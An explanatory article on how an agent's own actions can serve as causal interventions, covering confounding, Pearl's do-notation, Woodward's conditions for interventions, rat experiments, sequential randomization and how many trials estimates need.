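# How an agent's own actions can serve as experiments that reveal cause and effect in its environment

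## What can an agent learn by acting that it cannot learn by watching?

In computer science, an *agent* is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a program that plays video games, or a person at a control panel. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward, a numerical score that its designers attach to outcomes. Causal inference, a branch of statistics, studies what would change if somebody changed something, rather than what tends to occur together. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee point out in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields developed with almost no contact. This is odd, because an agent choosing between two actions needs to predict what each would cause, and a correlation is a poor guide to that. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning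 is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) repeats the stock warning that visits to the doctor are correlated with illness, but staying away from the doctor would not make people healthier.

An agent can learn to make such predictions by watching somebody else act, or by acting and seeing what happens. Watching takes fewer resources and is usually safer, but the two methods can lead to different predictions even with unlimited data. An example with one door shows why.

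### A door, a light and two buttons

*Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) describes a door controlled by two buttons, A and B, where the colour of a light determines which button works. The light is red 60% of the time, and then only A opens the door. The other 40% of the time it is green, and only B opens the door. The learner can see which button someone presses and whether the door opens. It knows that the light is involved in the mechanism, but it is colour-blind and cannot tell red from green.

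Suppose the learner watches a person with normal sight who always presses the working button. The door opens every time the person presses A and every time they press B, so the learner's observations give it no reason to prefer either button.

Now the learner presses the buttons itself. Its choice cannot depend on the light, so A works on the 60% of presses when the light is red, and B works on the 40% when it is green. The learner should therefore press A, which it could not have learned from the flawless demonstrations.

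More watching would not have helped. Imagine a second door, not in the paper, that opens when either button is pressed, whatever the light, and a person who presses A 60% of the time out of habit. At both doors, the learner would see A pressed 60% of the time, B pressed 40% of the time, and the door open every time. Yet if the learner pressed A itself, the first door would open 60% of the time and the second would always open. Statisticians say a quantity is *identified* when the process that generates the data fixes it uniquely, so that unlimited data would reveal it. The data from watching do not identify the effect of pressing A.

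A few terms help explain what went wrong. The *state* is the condition of the environment at a given moment, including whatever the learner cannot see. In this example, it is the colour of the light. An *action* is what the agent does, which here is pressing A or B. The agent's *record*, called the history in the technical literature, is everything it has observed and done so far. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. The sighted person's policy is "A on red, B on green". The colour-blind learner can toss a coin, alternate, or press A all day, but its policy cannot depend on the colour.

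The *transition model* gives the probabilities of what happens next, given the present situation and the action taken. The door's transition model contains only zeros and ones for a person who sees the light, but 60% and 40% for the colour-blind learner. That learner is right to plan with 60% and 40%, because those are the chances it faces when it walks up to the panel.

The light is a *confounder*, a common cause of an action and its apparent effect that the learner does not take into account. Schulte and Poupart illustrate why the learner's knowledge matters with a hockey player whose injury affects both the decision to shoot and the chance of scoring. The player knows about the injury but the coach does not, so the same matches are confounded only for the coach.

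Outside toy examples, the hidden factor that influences both an action and its outcome can be almost anything. Gasse and colleagues describe physicians who prescribe certain treatments to wealthy patients. Those patients can also afford healthier lives, so a program that learns from medical records that omit wealth will attribute their good health to the treatment. They also describe a robot car that learns from human drivers, who see more of the pavement than its camera does. The drivers brake when they notice someone waiting to cross, and a moment later the pedestrian steps into the camera's view. A naive learner could conclude that braking makes pedestrians appear, and that it can avoid hitting them by never braking.

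### The arrow from the light to the button

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. While the sighted person is at the panel, the door's graph has three arrows: from the light to the button, from the light to the door, and from the button to the door. The button and the door are therefore connected both directly and through the light, and the watcher's tally mixes the two connections.

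When the colour-blind learner takes over, the arrow from the light to the button disappears and the other two remain. The light still affects the door but no longer affects which button is pressed, so any remaining association between button and door is due to the button.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation *do(a)* for an *intervention*, which sets an action or variable to a value independently of its usual causes. $P(\text{open} \mid A)$ is how often the door opens when somebody presses A. $P(\text{open} \mid do(A))$ is how often it would open if something outside the usual arrangement caused A to be pressed. With the always-right demonstrator, $P(\text{open} \mid A)$ is 100% and $P(\text{open} \mid do(A))$ is 60%.

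The definition that Schulte and Poupart take from Pearl is mechanical. A causal graph lets one write the probability of a whole episode as a product with one factor per variable, each factor conditional on that variable's direct causes. For the watched door:

$$P(\text{light}, \text{button}, \text{door}) = P(\text{light}) \times P(\text{button} \mid \text{light}) \times P(\text{door} \mid \text{light}, \text{button})$$

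To intervene on the button, delete the middle factor, fix the button at the chosen value, and leave everything else alone:

$$P(\text{light}, \text{door} \mid do(A)) = P(\text{light}) \times P(\text{door} \mid \text{light}, A)$$

The deleted factor was the sighted person's policy. The rest describes only the environment, so the result carries over from the person at the panel to anyone else who presses. This assumes that everything else stays the same when someone else presses. If the light changed colour whenever a stranger walked up, deleting one factor would not describe what happens.

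Bareinboim and colleagues place this difference in a hierarchy of three activities: seeing, as the watcher does; doing, as the presser does; and imagining. Imagining covers questions about how the past could have gone differently, such as whether braking hard prevented an accident.

### What the watcher could do if someone noted the light

Adding up the last equation over the two colours gives the *adjustment formula*:

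$$P(\text{open} \mid do(\text{button})) = \sum_{\text{light}} P(\text{light}) \times P(\text{open} \mid \text{light}, \text{button})$$

A watcher could estimate every term on the right if the sighted person called out the colour before each press. The watcher would sort the presses by colour, work out how often each button succeeds within each colour, and average those rates for each button, weighting each colour by how common it is overall.

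The always-right demonstrator defeats even this. That person never presses B on red, so the watcher has no idea what B does on red, and one of the terms is missing. (The requirement that every action has some chance of occurring in every situation of interest is called positivity.) Gasse and colleagues also use a more fallible person, who presses A on 90% of red lights and on 40% of green ones. Per 100 presses, that works out as follows:

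| | Red light (60) | Green light (40) | What the colour-blind watcher sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 54 presses, all open | 16 presses, none open | 54 of 70 open: 77% |
| **B** | 6 presses, none open | 24 presses, all open | 24 of 30 open: 80% |

The watcher now prefers B, the worse button, only because it weights the lights incorrectly. Red lights make up 77% of the occasions on which this person presses A, but only 60% of all occasions. Weighting the lights by their share of all occasions gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 60% for A and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 40% for B, the same figures the learner finds by pressing the buttons.

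So a watcher can sometimes reach the same answer, if the demonstrator's behavior varies enough and the watcher records the right things. But the watcher has to suspect that the light matters and find someone to report it, whereas the presser would reach the same 60% and 40% without knowing there was a light. Acting does not make up for careless watching, however. In the simulations in *Using Confounded Data in Latent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2023), an agent that naively mixed confounded observations into its own experience learned more slowly.

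### Why Fisher shuffled the plots

Experimenters cut this kind of arrow long before anyone built a learning machine. Ronald Fisher, who joined the Rothamsted agricultural station in England as a statistician in 1919, had to compare treatments on uneven ground. Fisher (1932), in *Principles of Plot Experimentation in Relation to the Statistical Interpretation*, describes an acre of wheat chosen because it looked uniform. Mercer and Hall treated the whole acre the same way and harvested it in 500 small plots in 1910. Even after smoothing, the yield ranged from about 27 bushels an acre in the poor areas to about 37 in the good ones.

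Soil has the same role here as the light. If the experimenter lays out the manures in a regular pattern, the pattern may match one in the ground, and the experimenter then mistakes an effect of the soil for an effect of the manure. Fisher's remedy for five treatments on 20 strips of land, given in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925, reproduced online by Classics in the History of Psychology), was to shuffle 20 cards and assign the treatments in the order in which the cards fall. Neither the soil nor any cause that nobody has thought of can influence the order of the cards. *Fisher's Game with the Devil* (Senn, 1994) quotes a passage in which the statistician Dennis Lindley singles out this protection against unknown causes as the advantage of randomization.

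According to *The origin of randomization*, a historical essay from the University of Cambridge, Fisher's own main point was that a random layout gives a valid estimate of error. If chance alone decides which plots get the same treatment, the variation among those plots is a fair basis for judging the differences between treatments. Fisher first tried to explain this in *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926). He later recalled that experimenters had been confusing two aims, increasing precision and measuring it reliably.

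Cutting the arrow into an action removes confounding, but any single result can still be wrong. Senn (2020), in *Randomisation is not about balance, nor about homogeneity but about randomness*, argues that many things besides the treatment contribute to the difference observed in a randomised trial. In Gasse and colleagues' door example, the learner presses each of the two buttons ten times and, by bad luck, each opens the door on half its presses. The resulting estimate is wrong even though nothing confounds the twenty presses.

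Medicine adopted the practice from agriculture. Matthews (2026) recounts that the medical statistician Donald Mainland argued against alternating treatments from one patient to the next, partly because alternation "would permit manipulation". A doctor who knows which treatment comes next can pick a patient to suit it, which makes the patient's condition a cause of the treatment again.

### From a trial to an agent

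In Fisher's trials, manures were randomly assigned to strips before the harvest, so no yield could affect which strip got which manure. An agent, by contrast, acts in sequence, and each action may depend on how the earlier ones turned out. A learner that has seen A fail three times in a row, for example, may well try B next. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a policy as a series of decision rules that respond to an evolving history of perceptions and past decisions.

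The agent also bears the consequences of its experiments. Once the colour-blind learner has good reason to favour A, each further press of B just to refine its estimate lowers the chance of opening the door by 20 percentage points. When an agent chooses actions for what it can learn from them, and not only for their expected reward, this is called *exploration*, and it usually means giving up some reward.

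A second problem in Gasse and colleagues' experiments, taken from earlier literature, has higher stakes. An agent must choose between two closed doors, one hiding a treasure worth 10 points and the other a tiger that loses it 100. It can listen for the tiger before choosing, but each attempt loses it 1 point, and the roar seems to come from the correct door only 85% of the time. These figures imply that opening a door without listening loses 45 points on average. After one roar, opening the other door still loses an average of 6.5 points, but after two roars from the same side it gains about 6.7. An agent that knows the rules can work out when to stop listening, while one that has to learn them from its own experience finds out the penalty for meeting the tiger by opening the wrong door.

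Gasse and colleagues remark that in settings like medicine and driving, it is impractical to intervene often just to see what happens. Three questions remain about any agent that learns by acting. When does its action count as an intervention, given that the agent chose it for reasons that may themselves have causes in the environment? Which causal effects can the agent identify from its interventions, and for which situations? And what burdens and risks do those interventions impose on the agent and on the people and things around it?

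## When does an agent's own action count as an intervention?

The colour-blind learner's button presses counted as interventions because the light could not influence them. It made no difference whether the learner was a person or a program, or whether it pressed of its own free will. Free action is still central to some philosophers' accounts of causation, and the dispute over this produced a checklist that applies to people, rats and machines.

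### Causes as means to an end

In 1993 Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that one event causes another if and only if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. James Woodward, a critic of the proposal, illustrates it with a barometer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. Low air pressure lowers the barometer's reading and also brings storms, which is why low readings and storms go together. But nobody can start a storm by pushing the needle down, so under the proposal, lowering the needle does not cause storms.

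Menzies and Price ask how probable a storm would be if an agent freely set the barometer needle low, with no earlier events leading up to the act. If a storm is no more likely than in general, the correlation between low readings and storms is spurious. In Pearl's notation, $P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low}))$ equals $P(\text{storm})$, although $P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low})$ is higher.

One objection is that "bringing about" already means causing, which would make the definition circular. Menzies and Price answered that everyone learns in early childhood what it is like to do one thing and thereby achieve another, before they have any general idea of causes. They compared causation with colour, because a child can learn what looks red by being shown red things, without first having a theory of redness.

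Another worry is that nobody can push a continental plate, yet friction between plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. Menzies and Price replied that the earthquake resembles smaller models that seismologists can manipulate. Woodward objects that a model can resemble a real earthquake and still leave out processes that matter at full scale. The seismologist already needs to know something about the causes to tell which resemblances matter.

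### Freely chosen and still misleading

Woodward's more damaging objection is that a free action can still give the wrong answer. Suppose the experimenter looks up the air pressure and freely decides to set the barometer to match. Storms will still follow low readings, as if the readings caused them, because the setting depends on the pressure. This would be true even if the decision had no deterministic cause.

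Woodward's second case shows why it would not be enough for Menzies and Price to add that the free act must be uncorrelated with other causes of the outcome. An experimenter gives patients a drug that has no effect on their illness, but they recover faster because being treated makes them feel looked after. Even if the experimenter drew lots to decide which patients to treat, those who took the drug would do better than those who did not, because the act of giving it helps them in a way that does not depend on the drug.

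Woodward and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock therefore replaced free action with four conditions. Something counts as an intervention on a supposed cause, with respect to a given outcome, if:

1. It alone settles the value of the supposed cause, so that the usual influences on that cause no longer matter.
2. It does not affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the supposed cause. (The placebo fails here.)
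3. Nothing that brings it about also affects the outcome by such a route. (The experimenter who checks the pressure fails here.)
4. It leaves the other causes of the outcome as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from the intervention through the supposed cause to the outcome.

None of these conditions requires a person or a free choice, so a gust of wind could satisfy them, and a scientist could fail to despite being careful. They also don't depend on whether the supposed cause affects the outcome. This makes experiments possible, because one can check that a lottery decided who got a drug without knowing whether the drug works. One does need other causal knowledge, for example that the lottery has no effect on recovery except possibly through the drug. Woodward accepts that his account cannot explain causation in purely non-causal terms.

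Woodward's conditions also serve a different purpose from Pearl's $do(a)$. They help us decide whether a particular event, such as a button press, made the kind of clean change that $do(a)$ represents. Pearl's calculation deletes a factor from a formula, which we can do whether or not anything in the world could make such a change.

Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, concedes that not all actions are interventions, but he thinks the comparison with colour still holds. People also correct their colour judgments, for instance when they learn that a shop's lighting makes a tie look the wrong colour. Price suggests that people similarly start by trusting what their actions seem to reveal, and learn when not to.

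He quotes Woodward's similar psychological hypothesis that human beings, and perhaps some animals, treat their voluntary actions as interventions by default. This usually works. For example, someone who flips an unfamiliar wall switch and sees a lamp go on and off can normally conclude that the switch controls the lamp. The assumption fails for a doctor who unknowingly gives a new drug to the healthier patients.

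Price and Woodward still disagree about whether the idea of an intervention makes sense without an agent's point of view. Price argues that causal judgments depend on what an agent can know before acting and what it believes it controls. The disagreement makes little difference to whether a particular experiment can be trusted, because both accept that an action can fail to be an intervention and that further evidence can reveal the failure.

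### Do rats know when they made the noise themselves?

Woodward's suggestion about animals is testable. In *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006) tested whether rats distinguish between an event they caused themselves and the same event with another cause. Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, explain this well-known experiment with the analogy of a doorbell. Someone who has just rung their own doorbell does not take the chime as a sign of visitors.

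Blaisdell and colleagues' *Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats* describes the training. For six days, 32 rats experienced three kinds of trial, each four times a day: a light followed by a tone, the light followed by sugar water, and a noise together with sugar water. (Some rats had a click instead of the light, and for some the tone and noise swapped roles.) The researchers hoped the rats would learn to treat the light as a common cause of the tone and the sugar water.

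They then put a lever into each chamber. When one rat pressed its lever, the tone sounded in its own chamber and a neighbouring one, so two rats heard the same tones at the same times but only one had produced them. The researchers counted how often each rat poked its nose into the feeder. A rat that hears a tone it didn't produce might infer that the light has been on and that food is coming, but a rat that produced the tone itself has no reason to infer this.

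Equipment failures and exclusions left 23 rats. Those that had produced the tone poked the feeder less than those that had only heard it, a difference significant at the 5% level. The noise, which had accompanied food directly, produced no such difference. But the test of whether pressing mattered more for the tone than for the noise gave exactly p = 0.05, so this first result is not strong evidence.

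A second experiment used 40 rats. Some learned that the light came before the tone, others that the tone came before the light, and then all learned that the light came before food. For the second group, the tone led to the light and the light to food, so a rat that produced the tone itself had no reason to expect less food. The results fitted this reasoning between 10 and 20 seconds after the tone ended, when pressing reduced nose pokes if the light had been the common cause of the tone and food (p < 0.01), but not if the tone had come first. While the tone was sounding, however, pressing reduced nose pokes overall, with no sign that the order of training mattered. Among the rats that only listened, those trained with the tone first poked less in the later period than those trained with the light first, and the researchers could not explain why.

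Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, proposed a simpler explanation: a rat busy with the lever cannot also have its nose in the feeder. Blaisdell and colleagues had anticipated this. In their first experiment, rats that pressed for the noise still poked the feeder often, and rats that produced the tone pressed about as often as those that only heard it (an average of 21 presses against 19). But in the second experiment, a programming error destroyed the lever data. According to Bowers and Timberlake, when Dwyer and colleagues repeated the main comparison and also recorded lever presses, the rats pressed much more during tones they had produced. Dwyer and colleagues also found similar differences in control conditions, where causal reasoning gives no reason to expect them.

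Bowers and Timberlake then ran their own version of the experiment with 20 rats, recording behaviour continuously and analysing it in two-second steps. They found the same drop in nose pokes (p = 0.003), but the rats that produced the tone had poked the feeder more than their partners in the ten seconds before they pressed. Neither causal reasoning nor being busy at the lever explains those extra pokes. For delay alone to explain the data, a press would have to keep the rat from the feeder for about 14 seconds, although the lever was right beside the feeder. Rats whose levers did nothing showed a similar rise and fall in nose pokes around their presses.

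Bowers and Timberlake think that hungry rats feed in a sequence, first nosing around and then grabbing. The rats that produced the tone heard it as they grabbed, while their partners heard the same tone at whatever point in the sequence they happened to be, so pairing the rats did not put them in the same state. If this is right, the experiment broke one of Woodward's conditions. It compared self-produced tones with other tones, but a rat's motivation affected both when it produced a tone and how much it poked the feeder.

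It therefore remains unclear whether rats treat their own actions as interventions. Bowers and Timberlake grant that the drop matches what a rational reasoner with the right causal graph would do. But Dwyer and Waldmann, who come from opposite sides of the dispute, note in a joint paper that the larger claims about animals depend on showing that simpler mechanisms cannot produce the same behaviour.

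### When looking first does no harm

For a learning agent, the supposed cause is the action its body or software carries out, the outcome is the next state or reward, and the intervention is whatever the policy does to select the action. If a program tosses a coin to choose between two buttons, and its choice goes straight to the motor, the coin toss normally meets all four conditions.

Most useful policies choose actions based on what the agent observes, rather than at random. A car that brakes when it sees brake lights ahead is responding to something that also affects whether it will crash. It is in the same position as the experimenter who checked the air pressure. If agents could learn causal effects only from actions that exactly met Woodward's conditions, they would have to choose actions without using their observations whenever they wanted to learn.

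Schulte and Poupart prove a lemma that gets around this. Let $A$ be the action, $Y$ the outcome, and $X$ a set of variables that includes every direct cause of the action. Then:

$$P(Y \mid X = x, do(A = a)) = P(Y \mid X = x, A = a)$$

When situations are alike in everything that influenced the agent's choice, what follows its action is the same as what would follow if something outside the agent had set that action.

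The proof is short, and starts from the same product of factors as for the watched door. One of these is $P(a \mid \text{causes of } a)$, the policy's factor. Write $R(y, x, a)$ for the product of all the others, summed over any variables not named in the formula. Since $x$ fixes all the causes of the action, the policy's factor is the same number whatever the outcome, and it cancels:

$$P(y \mid x, a) = \frac{P(a \mid \text{causes}) \times R(y, x, a)}{P(a \mid \text{causes}) \times \sum_{y'} R(y', x, a)} = \frac{R(y, x, a)}{\sum_{y'} R(y', x, a)}$$

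Intervening on the action deletes the policy's factor. That factor has already cancelled here, so the right-hand side equals $P(y \mid x, do(a))$ as well. The cancellation also requires the policy's factor to be greater than zero (positivity), because we cannot divide by zero.

Schulte and Poupart consider a hockey player who knows whether they are injured, while their coach does not. The player and the opposing goalie are each healthy half the time. The player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and scores only if the goalie is unhealthy. When the coach sees this player shoot from close range, the shot goes in half the time. But if the coach ordered the same shot without knowing about the player's health, it would go in only a quarter of the time, because half the time the player would be injured and could not score. For a player who knows they are healthy, the chance is one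 half whether the shot is observed or ordered.

An experimenter who checks the pressure before setting a barometer's needle can still find out that the needle does not affect the weather, by comparing different settings on days with the same pressure. This works if the experimenter remembers the pressure and varies the setting among those days. When an agent acts repeatedly, anything it has seen or done before can influence its next action, so the same comparison may require its whole record of observations and actions.

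### Is an agent "transparent to itself"?

To apply the lemma, the agent must account for everything that influenced its choice and might also affect the outcome. Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent learning from its own experience can do this because it is "transparent to itself". It learns from the same observations that its policy used, so no common cause of its action and the outcome is hidden from it. If the policy occasionally uses a random number to choose an action, the agent does not need to know the number, provided that the number affects nothing but the action.

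People are not always transparent in this way. Schulte and Poupart discuss Bareinboim's example of a gambler whose drunkenness affects which bets they choose, possibly without their noticing. Schulte and Poupart reply that a computer program is different, because its interface defines its possible inputs and hence the causes of its outputs.

This is a good argument about the command that a program issues, but transparency needs more than access to the right inputs. A program may have all the relevant information when it chooses an action, then fit a model that leaves some of it out, which brings the confounder back. The physical machine's behaviour may also have causes that its interface leaves out. For example, hot weather might make a robot's processor overheat and skip commands while also making its wheels slip, but the software's list of inputs would not include the heat.

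Bareinboim suggests that the gambler treat the intention as evidence. A gambler who notices a sudden urge to make a risky bet can take it as a sign of being drunk and reconsider. To do this, an agent must keep track of what it was about to do separately from what it did. Engineers have to make the same distinction when something comes between a program's command and the machine's movement.

### The car that brakes when told to accelerate

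A hypothetical self-driving car has a learning program and a safety filter. The road is icy on 30% of trips. Only the filter can detect ice, and when the road is icy it changes the program's "accelerate" commands to "brake". When the car accelerates, the risk of a crash is 0.02 on a dry road and 0.5 on ice. When it brakes, the risk is 0.01 on a dry road and 0.1 on ice.

The program tosses a fair coin to choose its command on each of 2,000 trips, of which 1,400 are dry and 600 icy. On dry roads the car accelerates 700 times and brakes 700 times, with 14 and 7 crashes. On icy roads it brakes all 600 times, with 60 crashes. The estimated risk depends on whether one sorts the trips by what the car did or by what the program told it to do:

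| | Accelerate | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by executed action | 14 crashes in 700 trips: 0.020 | 67 crashes in 1,300 trips: 0.052 |
| Sorted by command | 44 crashes in 1,000 trips: 0.044 | 37 crashes in 1,000 trips: 0.037 |
| True effect of the executed action | 0.164 | 0.037 |

Accelerating has a risk of 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.164, more than four times the risk of braking, which is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.037. But when the program sorts its data by executed action, accelerating looks less than half as risky as braking. The fair coin decided only the command, while ice helped decide the executed action, so the program has compared accelerating on dry roads with braking on a mixture of dry and icy ones.

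Sorting by command avoids this mistake because nothing about the road influenced the coin. It correctly estimates what happens when the program issues each command with the filter in place. The figure for braking is also the true effect of braking, since the filter never changes that command. But the 0.044 for accelerating includes 300 icy trips on which the car braked instead. Similarly, in the placebo case, a fair lottery measures the effect of giving patients the drug but not the effect of the drug itself.

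The figures the designers need depend on whether they plan to keep the filter. If they keep it, 0.044 against 0.037 is the right comparison for choosing commands. If they remove it because the program seems to drive safely, the risk from a command to accelerate rises to 0.164. The program could not have estimated this risk from its own trips, even with a perfect record of the ice, because the car never accelerated on ice. Given only that 30% of roads are icy and that accelerating on dry ones carries a risk of 0.02, the overall risk of accelerating could be anything from 0.014 to 0.314.

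Such filters can also affect what an agent learns to do. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) examines agents whose actions may be changed after they choose them, and finds that different learning algorithms adapt to this differently. It therefore matters whether the designers record the command, the executed action or both, and which one the learning algorithm treats as the agent's action.

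### When someone else sees the action coming

Other agents can also interfere. If the car brakes and the driver behind slows down in response, that reaction is part of the effect of braking, not interference. But suppose the car also announces each command by radio. On an icy road, nearby drivers would hear "accelerate" and make room while the car was actually braking. The command would then affect the chance of a crash other than through the action the car executed.

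A subtler problem arises when others can predict the agent's actions. Suppose a footballer kicks 70% of penalties to the right, choosing the side with a random number each time, and a goalkeeper who has studied past matches always dives right. Kicks to the right score 50% of the time and kicks to the left 90%. These figures are not confounded, because the goalkeeper knows the footballer's habits but not the random number, so kicking left on the next penalty would raise the chance of scoring from 50% to 90%.

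If the footballer concluded that kicking left was best and did it every time, the goalkeeper would soon notice and start diving left, and the success rate would fall back towards 50%. The original kicks were interventions on the direction of the ball while the goalkeeper's expectations stayed the same. Changing the policy changes those expectations too. In Price's terms, the goalkeeper's expectations are fixed when the footballer is choosing a single kick, but the footballer can influence them over a season.

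If the goalkeeper can instead read the direction from the footballer's run-up, the decision to kick left changes both where the ball goes and where the goalkeeper dives, even in a single kick. The footballer's results still measure how often a kick to the left scores with that run-up, but they underestimate how often it would score if the run-up didn't reveal the direction.

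## When do exploratory actions identify the transition model?

Schulte and Poupart's lemma concerns a single action, but most agents act many times without seeing the whole state of their environment. Their experience can still identify the transition model, as long as the policy uses only the record and private randomness, meaning random numbers that affect nothing except the choice of action. Write $h_t$ for the record at time $t$, $a_t$ for the action the agent then takes, and $o_{t+1}$ for what it observes next. Gasse and colleagues show that for such a policy, even in an environment with hidden states, the effect of an action equals an ordinary conditional probability:

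$$P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, do(a_t)) = P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The agent can estimate the right-hand side by counting what followed each action after each record. That quantity does not depend on the policy, so with enough data, two agents with different policies would reach the same estimate, provided that both sometimes take the action in question.

### Why the policy cancels out

In the shortest case, the environment starts in a hidden state $s_0$, which produces an observation $o_0$. The agent takes an action $a_0$, the state changes to $s_1$, and the agent sees $o_1$. Since the agent never sees the states, the probability of what it does see is a sum over all of them:

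$$P(o_0, a_0, o_1) = \sum_{s_0, s_1} P(s_0)\, P(o_0 \mid s_0)\, \pi(a_0 \mid o_0)\, P(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)\, P(o_1 \mid s_1)$$

The factor $\pi(a_0 \mid o_0)$ is the policy. It contains neither $s_0$ nor $s_1$, so it is the same in every term and can move outside the sum. Everything left inside describes the environment. A longer run has one policy factor for each action, and all of them move outside in the same way. Writing $M$ for the sum that remains:

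$$P(h_t, a_t, o_{t+1}) = \pi(a_0 \mid h_0) \times \dots \times \pi(a_t \mid h_t) \times M(h_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

To get the probability of the next observation given the record and the action, divide this by its own total over all possible next observations $o'$. The policy factors then cancel, as in the lemma:

$$P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \frac{M(h_t, a_t, o_{t+1})}{\sum_{o'} M(h_t, a_t, o')}$$

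This also equals $P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, do(a_t))$, because intervening on $a_t$ removes only a factor that has already dropped out. The result would be the same if something outside the agent had also set all the earlier actions.

If the policy could respond to the hidden state, its factor would be $\pi(a_0 \mid o_0, s_0)$ and would have to stay inside the sum, where it would give extra weight to the states in which that action is more likely. This is how the sighted person's presses misled the colour-blind watcher. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) gives a general proof that, without further assumptions, watching someone does not identify the effect of a sequence of actions unless that person always performs it.

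### Robins and the smelter workers

The idea behind this result predates its use in reinforcement learning. In *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (1986), the epidemiologist James Robins considered workers exposed to a hazard for years. Those who become disabled are more likely to die, and they also tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure. If analysts ignore disability, long exposure looks safe because healthy people stay at work longest. If they compare only workers who are equally disabled, they can miss any harm the hazard did by disabling people.

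Robins's solution was to treat the data as if they came from a trial that had assigned exposure at random but had lost the record of each person's assigned treatment plan. When he reanalysed data on copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic, he found that arsenic increased both total deaths and lung cancer deaths, which standard methods had missed.

The condition that makes this work became known as *sequential randomization*. At each stage, the odds of each treatment may depend on everything recorded so far, but not on anything else that affects the outcome. Robins (1999) warns in *Association, Causation, and Marginal Structural Models* that observational data cannot show whether an unmeasured factor violates this condition. The designers of an artificial agent can instead check what information its policy receives.

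*Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment strategies* (Dawid and Didelez, 2010) shows how to combine such one-step predictions to evaluate an untried strategy. The method starts from the final outcome and works backwards, averaging at each stage over what the strategy might do and what might be observed.

Suppose the light at the two-button door keeps its colour for two presses. A learner that tosses a coin to choose each button will find that, when pressed first, A opens the door 60% of the time, and that B always opens it if A has just failed. It can then work out that pressing A, then B if the door stays shut, always opens the door within two presses (0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 1), while pressing A twice works only 60% of the time.

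### What can break the result

The equation holds only if the agent keeps its whole record, or at least every part that matters. Suppose the learner at the two-press door chooses its first button by coin toss, then repeats a button that worked and switches after one that failed. Its second press always opens the door. If it forgets the first press and tallies only the second, both buttons appear to work 100% of the time, although a second press chosen by coin toss would succeed 60% of the time with A and 40% with B. The light determined whether the first press worked, and that result determined the second choice, so the learner's own policy has recreated the confounding it saw when watching the sighted person.

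*Positivity* also fails for this policy. The learner never presses A again after A has failed, so its data can't show what would happen if it did. Gasse and colleagues require every action to have some chance of being chosen after every record. For evaluating one particular strategy, Dawid and Didelez require this only of the actions that the strategy might take. Engineers often add random noise to a controller's commands to make them more varied, though some actions are too dangerous to try even rarely.

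Even a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability teaches the agent only about states it can reach. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other with nonzero probability. This assumption fails for a robot that falls into a cellar and cannot climb the stairs. The robot can keep learning about the cellar, but it will learn nothing more about the upper floors unless someone carries it back up. Many theoretical results avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent acts in *episodes* and returns to a starting point after each one.

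The environment must also respond the same way when someone uses the model as it did when the agent collected the data. Dawid and Didelez give the example of a school that selects pupils for extra tutoring at home. Selection exposes the pupil and the family to new procedures and expectations that would probably be different if the pupil had asked for the tutoring. They stress that data gathered under one arrangement can never show that these responses would be the same under another. Gradual changes can be easier to handle. If a car's brakes wear out in a regular way, the agent can include their age in the record.

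The last requirement is that the set of models the agent chooses from contains the true probabilities. Gasse and colleagues pick the model that makes the recorded observations most probable. With unlimited data, this recovers the true probabilities if the requirement is met, and otherwise it gives an approximation that depends on the policy.

Suppose a heater warms a room by 4 degrees at both setting 1 and setting 2, but the agent's model assumes that warming is proportional to the setting. If the agent uses both settings equally often and fits the model by least squares, it will predict 4.8 degrees at setting 2. If it uses setting 1 nine times out of ten, it will predict about 6.8 degrees. In both cases the data are enough to identify the warming at each setting, but a proportional model cannot represent equal warming at both.

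This problem also affects formal guarantees. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2026) warns that applying a guarantee for linear models to the features of an arbitrary neural network can create misleading confidence, and recommends checking the fitted model's errors on held-out data.

### How many trials does it take?

Identification assumes unlimited data, but a real agent has only a limited number of trials. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an observed frequency $\hat{p}$ is likely to be from the true probability $p$ after $n$ independent trials:

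$$P(|\hat{p} - p| \geq \varepsilon) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For an estimate within 0.05 of the true probability with 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ and the right-hand side are both 0.05. Solving for $n$ gives $\ln(40) / (2 \times 0.05^2)$, or about 738 trials for each action in each situation. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 25 times as many, about 18,400. These numbers of trials are enough for any true probability, so they are often more than necessary.

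They also assume that the agent fixes the number of trials in advance. An agent that gives up on an action after a few bad results tends to underestimate it, because it never collects the later results that might have offset a run of bad luck.

An agent with 100 situations and 4 actions has 400 probabilities to estimate. With 738 trials each, it should expect up to 20 of the estimates to be off by more than 0.05. Limiting each estimate's chance of such an error to a 400th of 5% is enough to give 95% confidence that all 400 are within 0.05. This requires 1,937 trials each, or about 775,000 in total.

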